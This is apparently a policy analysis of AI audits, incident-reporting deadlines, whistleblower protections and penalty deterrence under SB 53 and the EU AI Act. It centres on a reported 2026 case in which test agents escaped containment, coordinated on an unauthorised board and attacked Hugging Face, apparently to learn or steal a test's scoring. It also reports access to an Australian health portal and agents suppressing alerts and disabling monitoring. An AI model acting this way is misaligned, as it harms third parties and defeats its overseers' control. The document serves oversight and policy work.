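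The state's costs are easier to estimate than the companies'. In 2025 the agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of AB 1405, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). METR's inquiry used $400,000 in tokens, which is 0.08 per cent of the $500 million revenue at which the state laws begin to apply to a developer. Staff time would probably cost more, but companies of that size should be able to afford the total. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise only $500,000 from the smallest of them, so a central pool would depend on the largest developers for most of its money.

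Audits could also delay releases. Testing at every stage of development, as California's experts recommend, could hold up a product if the auditor started late or ran out of staff. Embedded auditors would reduce this problem by working alongside the developers during training. No release has to wait for a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, because it examines a company's conduct over time. Some delay is justified when an auditor finds a dangerous fault, but a delay caused by a shortage of auditors protects nobody, so the state would need a deadline after which it decided the matter itself.

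The hardest objection to answer is that a clean audit may reassure people more than it should. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. In Gujarat, for example, the regulator received audit reports for years that put most plants just inside the pollution limit. If those reports led officials to inspect elsewhere, they were worse than no reports at all.

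Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Its standards would need government approval, and it would need the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want public assessments of audit quality, which would give auditors a reason to protect their reputation with people other than their clients.

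A standard format for audit reports would also help. Each report should state its assurance level, what the auditor requested but did not receive, and which conclusions rest on the company's word. Regulators could then see which claims the auditor tested and rely on a clean audit only for those.

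## Finding and penalising what a developer did not report

Auditors mostly work from what a company has noticed and written down. In July 2026, OpenAI did not know that its own AI agents were attacking another business until the victim told it, so no audit or self-report could have included the attack before then. Regulators need other ways to find such events, and penalties large enough that companies do not gain by hiding the ones they know about.

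### What a developer must report, and when

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a *critical safety incident* to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result
- the developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone
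- a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, turns into actual harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour

If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

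The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by the type of harm, and it covers more events in which nobody is injured. After the first report, a signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days of doing so.

| Rule | Event | First report due | The clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
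| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company learns that its model was involved |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

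The recommendations that Governor Newsom presented in November 2026 would shorten California's deadline to 48 hours.

Every deadline in the table runs from when the company finds out about the incident. A developer that monitors its models badly therefore gets more time to report, and one that never looks for incidents never misses a deadline. The Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to search for signs of incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easy for users and other companies to report problems.

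California also accepts reports from members of the public, through the same confidential portal that developers use, according to Cal OES. A company that found an AI agent in its systems could report it there, provided it knew or suspected that it was an AI agent.

### What employees may disclose

Employees often know about a problem before outsiders do. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

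An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to each person who reports a concern, and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

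These protections leave out many of the people who might notice a problem. A contractor would probably not qualify, and neither would an engineer who maintains the servers, because assessing risk is not part of that job. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also leaves journalists and independent evaluators off its list of recipients, so it might not cover contacts like those that two OpenAI researchers say they were fired for.

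State officials have treated the silencing of staff as a serious risk. In a letter of 3 August, fifteen attorneys general demanded that OpenAI take no adverse action against anyone for protected whistleblowing (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California has since accused the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety (NPR, in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

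### How the Hugging Face breach came out

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models when their agents left the environment that should have contained them and attacked Hugging Face. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says the attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the FBI, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July.

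OpenAI worked out on 20 July, seven days after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day. According to the letter from the Iowa Attorney General and the other states, OpenAI identified its own models only after the victim had gone to the FBI.

A shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 22 July under California's proposed 48-hour deadline, 25 July under the Code's five-day deadline and 4 August under SB 53's 15-day deadline. It went public before all three dates. The more important delay was the nine days OpenAI took to recognise the attack, which no deadline that starts at discovery can shorten.

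SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category on deception could apply. The state could argue that agents who coordinate without permission and leave a closed environment are subverting their developer's controls. OpenAI could answer that getting past a barrier is not deceiving anyone, or that the incident did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public does not know whether OpenAI filed a report, because the act keeps incident reports confidential.

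The EU Code explicitly lists cyberattacks, so the breach fits its five-day category much better. OpenAI could still dispute whether the AI Act covers research models, but one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly known because METR had tested it in June and published the results.

Outside investigators changed the account of what had happened. The attorneys general wrote that the agents had wanted to steal an answer key, and Hugging Face reached a similar view. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked. Better protection for the answer key would not remove that motive. METR also counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 that joined the attack.

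OpenAI may have had earlier warnings. The attorneys general relied on press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several tests running at once. These reports are based on unnamed sources, but according to KPBS, OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

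### The Australian portal and other late discoveries

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents gained access to an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites that month.

Much less is documented about how this came to light. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice lists foreign government databases holding sensitive health information among the targets that "OpenAI and third parties" identified after the Hugging Face attack. The department does not specify which targets OpenAI found and which others found. If the Medicare portal is one of those targets, it was identified at least 13 days after the access, and possibly six weeks or more after it if the access was early in June.

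Neither the complaint's introduction nor press accounts of the lawsuit give the date Australian officials learned of the access. When California served its subpoena, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had notified the affected organisations. If those included the Australian government, it knew by about the start of October. Judging OpenAI's conduct requires the dates of the access, the discovery and the notice, and an incident report should contain all three. SB 53 requires only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use.

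Anthropic also found its incidents late. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The timing suggests that one company's disclosure leads others to search their own records, though Anthropic may already have been looking. When one developer reports a new kind of incident, regulators could ask every other large developer to search its logs for the same thing and report back within a month.

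Monitoring may also fail because the agents being monitored interfere with it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI said in early October that agents it uses internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company should therefore keep at least one copy of its logs where its agents cannot change it.

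### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. No court has tested the state's allegations.

The California Department of Justice's main claim about self-reporting is that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly giving assurances about robust monitoring and about sandboxes strong enough to stop a model from doing damage outside them. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections when it experimented with its models, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before July that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report that cites the complaint, adds the more specific allegation that OpenAI never put in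 place the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers are right and cover the same kind of incident, OpenAI disclosed about a third of them.

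IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. A loss of control could mean that an agent visited a forbidden website or that it broke into a government database. Without a description of each case, a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI withheld more than 50 serious incidents or published the 27 that mattered.

The state says it could not get that description. It accuses OpenAI of having "thwarted" its investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents the company knows of. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). The state served its subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. That is a short time for a company to search the records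 of a whole testing programme, but it is long enough to hand over a list that OpenAI must already have had to arrive at its count of 80.

OpenAI denies hiding information. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem since July. He cited detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. He also argued that California was singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the leading developers have found in their systems.

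This last point has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their systems hacked into places they should not have. It would matter a good deal if the state were asking the court to treat loss of control as wrongful in itself. But it does not rebut the claim about assurances, because OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring could be misleading regardless of what happened at other companies.

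### Whether the state is suing under SB 53

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Press accounts describe only those two claims, and no amended complaint is known to have added a third.

SB 53 could still be used in the case through the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful" business practices. California courts let plaintiffs sue under that word for breaches of other statutes. The alleged failure to carry out the monitoring in the Preparedness Framework would suit this approach because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

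The state had good reasons to lead with the older laws. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public. SB 53 also provides only for civil penalties, but under the older laws the state has asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

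The state seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. But California courts can also count each misleading communication separately. A judge did so in a case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, and the penalty came to about $302 million after an appeal in 2022. If the state can show that OpenAI repeated its assurances to large numbers of people, the method of counting may affect the total more than the amount per violation.

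### When a fine deters

A company that weighs only money will report truthfully if the expected penalty for hiding something exceeds the gain, *G*. If *p* is the probability that the authorities find out and impose a fine *F*, the fine deters when *p* × *F* > *G*, so *p* must exceed *G*/*F*.

A company with $65 billion in yearly revenue could avoid delaying a product by leaving a bad test result out of its report. If the delay would have lasted three weeks and cost the company 5 per cent of its sales in that time, the omission would be worth roughly $200 million.

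SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the company earns in about eight minutes. Even if the state were certain to find out, the company would still be $199 million better off after paying for one violation. Fortune (2026) wrote in February that the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines, which would require several violations. If the state proved 80 violations and won the maximum for each, the $80 million total would still be less than half of the company's $200 million gain.

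The AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the fine if the provider breaches the Act, gives a misleading answer to a request for information, or refuses to give the AI Office access to a model. For a company with yearly revenue of $65 billion, the maximum fine is $1.95 billion.

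| Penalty | Amount for this company | Probability of being fined that would deter it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| SB 53, 80 violations | $80 million | None is high enough |
| AI Act, 1 per cent of revenue | $650 million | Above 31 per cent |
| AI Act, maximum of 3 per cent | $1.95 billion | Above 10 per cent |

The third row matters because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of revenue, but the record fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1 per cent of the company's revenue for the previous year.

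The probability of a fine depends on the checks described in the earlier sections. Rerunning ten of 100 results at random gave a 42 per cent chance of catching at least one of five wrong ones. If the Commission then proved its case and imposed a fine a third of the time, the company would face a 14 per cent risk of being fined. That risk is enough to deter it if the fine is the maximum, but not if it is 1 per cent of revenue. Without reruns, the risk may be close to zero, and no permitted fine would be large enough to deter the company.

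The formula leaves out costs that a company may fear more than the fine, such as losing customers and staff or being sued by investors. These costs add to *F*, so they could make a company honest in California as well, but they too arise only if someone finds out. Ordering a company to give up its profits, as California has asked the court to do, has the same weakness. If the company has a 40 per cent chance of getting caught and then loses only the $200 million it gained, it still keeps $120 million on average.

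### What Volkswagen and Boeing paid

Penalties for concealment in the two main comparison cases were far larger than SB 53 allows. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay the US government a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties for cheating on its emissions tests. Together these came to more than $7,000 for each of the nearly 600,000 affected cars in the United States. A year earlier the company had agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion there, mostly to buy back cars and compensate their owners. It later put the total cost of the scandal at more than €30 billion.

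These sums did not deter Volkswagen, because its managers did not expect to pay them. The company's only comparable American penalty had been $120,000 over its 1973 models, and its software had a good chance of escaping detection while regulators tested cars only on rollers. The billions became a deterrent for other carmakers afterwards, when regulators had also started testing on the road.

Boeing's case is closer to a failure of reporting. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA board that evaluated pilot training, because two Boeing pilots had misled the board about MCAS. Boeing settled in January 2021 for more than $2.5 billion, of which about $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to the families of the people who died. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, the prosecutors' estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training.

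A fine equal to the gain deters only if detection is certain. If Boeing had expected a 40 per cent chance of exposure, a fine of that size would have left it with an expected gain of about $146 million. Payments to airlines and families made the total much larger, but Boeing owed them only because two aircraft had crashed. The penalty would therefore have been much smaller if the concealment had come out before any accident, which is when a regulator would most like to catch a company.

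Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaching the settlement. A judge rejected a plea deal in December 2024. In 2025 the company reached a new agreement worth about $1.1 billion, including a second fine of $243.6 million, and the judge dismissed the criminal case that November.

Courts can also punish individuals, which may influence managers more than a fine that shareholders pay. An American court sentenced the Volkswagen manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years in prison and the engineer James Liang to 40 months. A jury acquitted the only Boeing employee charged, a former chief technical pilot. SB 53's penalties apply only to companies. AI developers also have no duty to send their safety cases to a federal agency as Boeing did, so prosecutors would find it much harder to bring a charge like the one against Boeing.

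### Lighter penalties for companies that report themselves

A regulator can also make it cheaper for a company to confess than to keep quiet. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that this need not weaken deterrence if the penalty for confessing is just below what a violator would expect to pay, on average, by keeping quiet.

If the company with $65 billion in revenue from the earlier example has a 10 per cent chance of paying the maximum EU fine, staying silent costs it $195 million on average. A fixed penalty of $190 million for companies that report themselves would make reporting slightly cheaper. The company would still expect to pay almost as much, so it would have almost as much reason to avoid the violation. The regulator would save the cost of finding the violation, and the company would avoid the risk of a fine ten times as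 large.

The size of the discount matters because a developer that paid nothing after reporting itself could break the rules whenever it liked, while none would come forward if they still had to pay the full $1.95 billion. In California, a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million fine costs a company $100,000 on average, so the penalty for reporting would have to be below that, and the saving would barely cover the legal fees. A discount scheme therefore works only if the full penalty is heavy. The AI Act has a heavy penalty and requires the Commission to weigh the gravity and duration of a breach, but it does not set a reduction for companies that report themselves.

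California's lawsuit may lead other developers to count fewer incidents and publish less. The state used OpenAI's own disclosures to build its case, according to KPBS, and the most damaging number in the complaint came from the company's answer to investigators. The state can reply that it sued because OpenAI disclosed too little, and that it would have treated a company with a full public list of incidents differently. To make that convincing, it would have to say in advance what a company gains by publishing such a list.

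### The risk that developers stop looking

Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators know what they have done. A developer may not know, and heavy penalties can give it a reason to stay ignorant. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, shows that when a company searches for wrongdoing by its staff, it deters some employees but also produces evidence that the government can use against it. If the penalty is large and takes no account of the search, the company may do better by searching less.

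The same could happen with AI tests. Suppose another week of testing has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a fault that would force a $200 million delay. That week would cost the company an average of $40 million in delays, plus staff and computing time. If the law punishes only companies that knew of a fault and hid it, the cheapest choice is not to run the test. A cautious lawyer might also advise staff to discuss strange results by phone instead of writing them down.

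American environmental law has dealt with this problem for decades. Under its audit policy, the EPA can waive most of the penalty for a violation that a company finds through its own systematic checks, discloses within 21 days and corrects promptly. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. The policy does not cover repeated violations, those that caused serious harm, or those that a regulator or a third party found first.

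Under similar terms, a developer that found an escaped agent in its own logs and reported it would pay little. OpenAI would not have qualified for a reduced penalty for the Hugging Face attack, because the victim found it. It might have qualified for some of the 80 incidents if its own checks had found them and it had reported each one promptly.

US pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA rather than to the FAA, which enforces the rules. NASA removes the names and studies the reports for patterns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will normally not suspend the pilot's licence or impose a fine, even if it learns of the violation some other way. Cal OES could collect reports of AI near misses on the same terms, separately from the Attorney General's investigations. The scheme would have to exclude deliberate concealment, as the aviation scheme excludes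 deliberate violations.

Incentives to report have little effect on a developer that has no monitoring. A regulator can penalise the lack of monitoring, which inspectors can detect before anything goes wrong. If an inspector has an 80 per cent chance of noticing that a company keeps no logs, a fine of just over $250 million is enough to deter a company that would gain $200 million by not keeping them. To deter the same company from hiding an incident for the same gain, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion if the incident had only a 10 per cent chance of coming out.

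SB 53 has no such penalty, since it does not require developers to keep logs. After the Hugging Face attack, the attorneys general of 15 other states had to ask OpenAI to preserve its records. They listed 11 categories of material, including earlier intrusions by its models and any concerns that staff had raised about safeguards, and warned of court sanctions if the company failed to preserve them.
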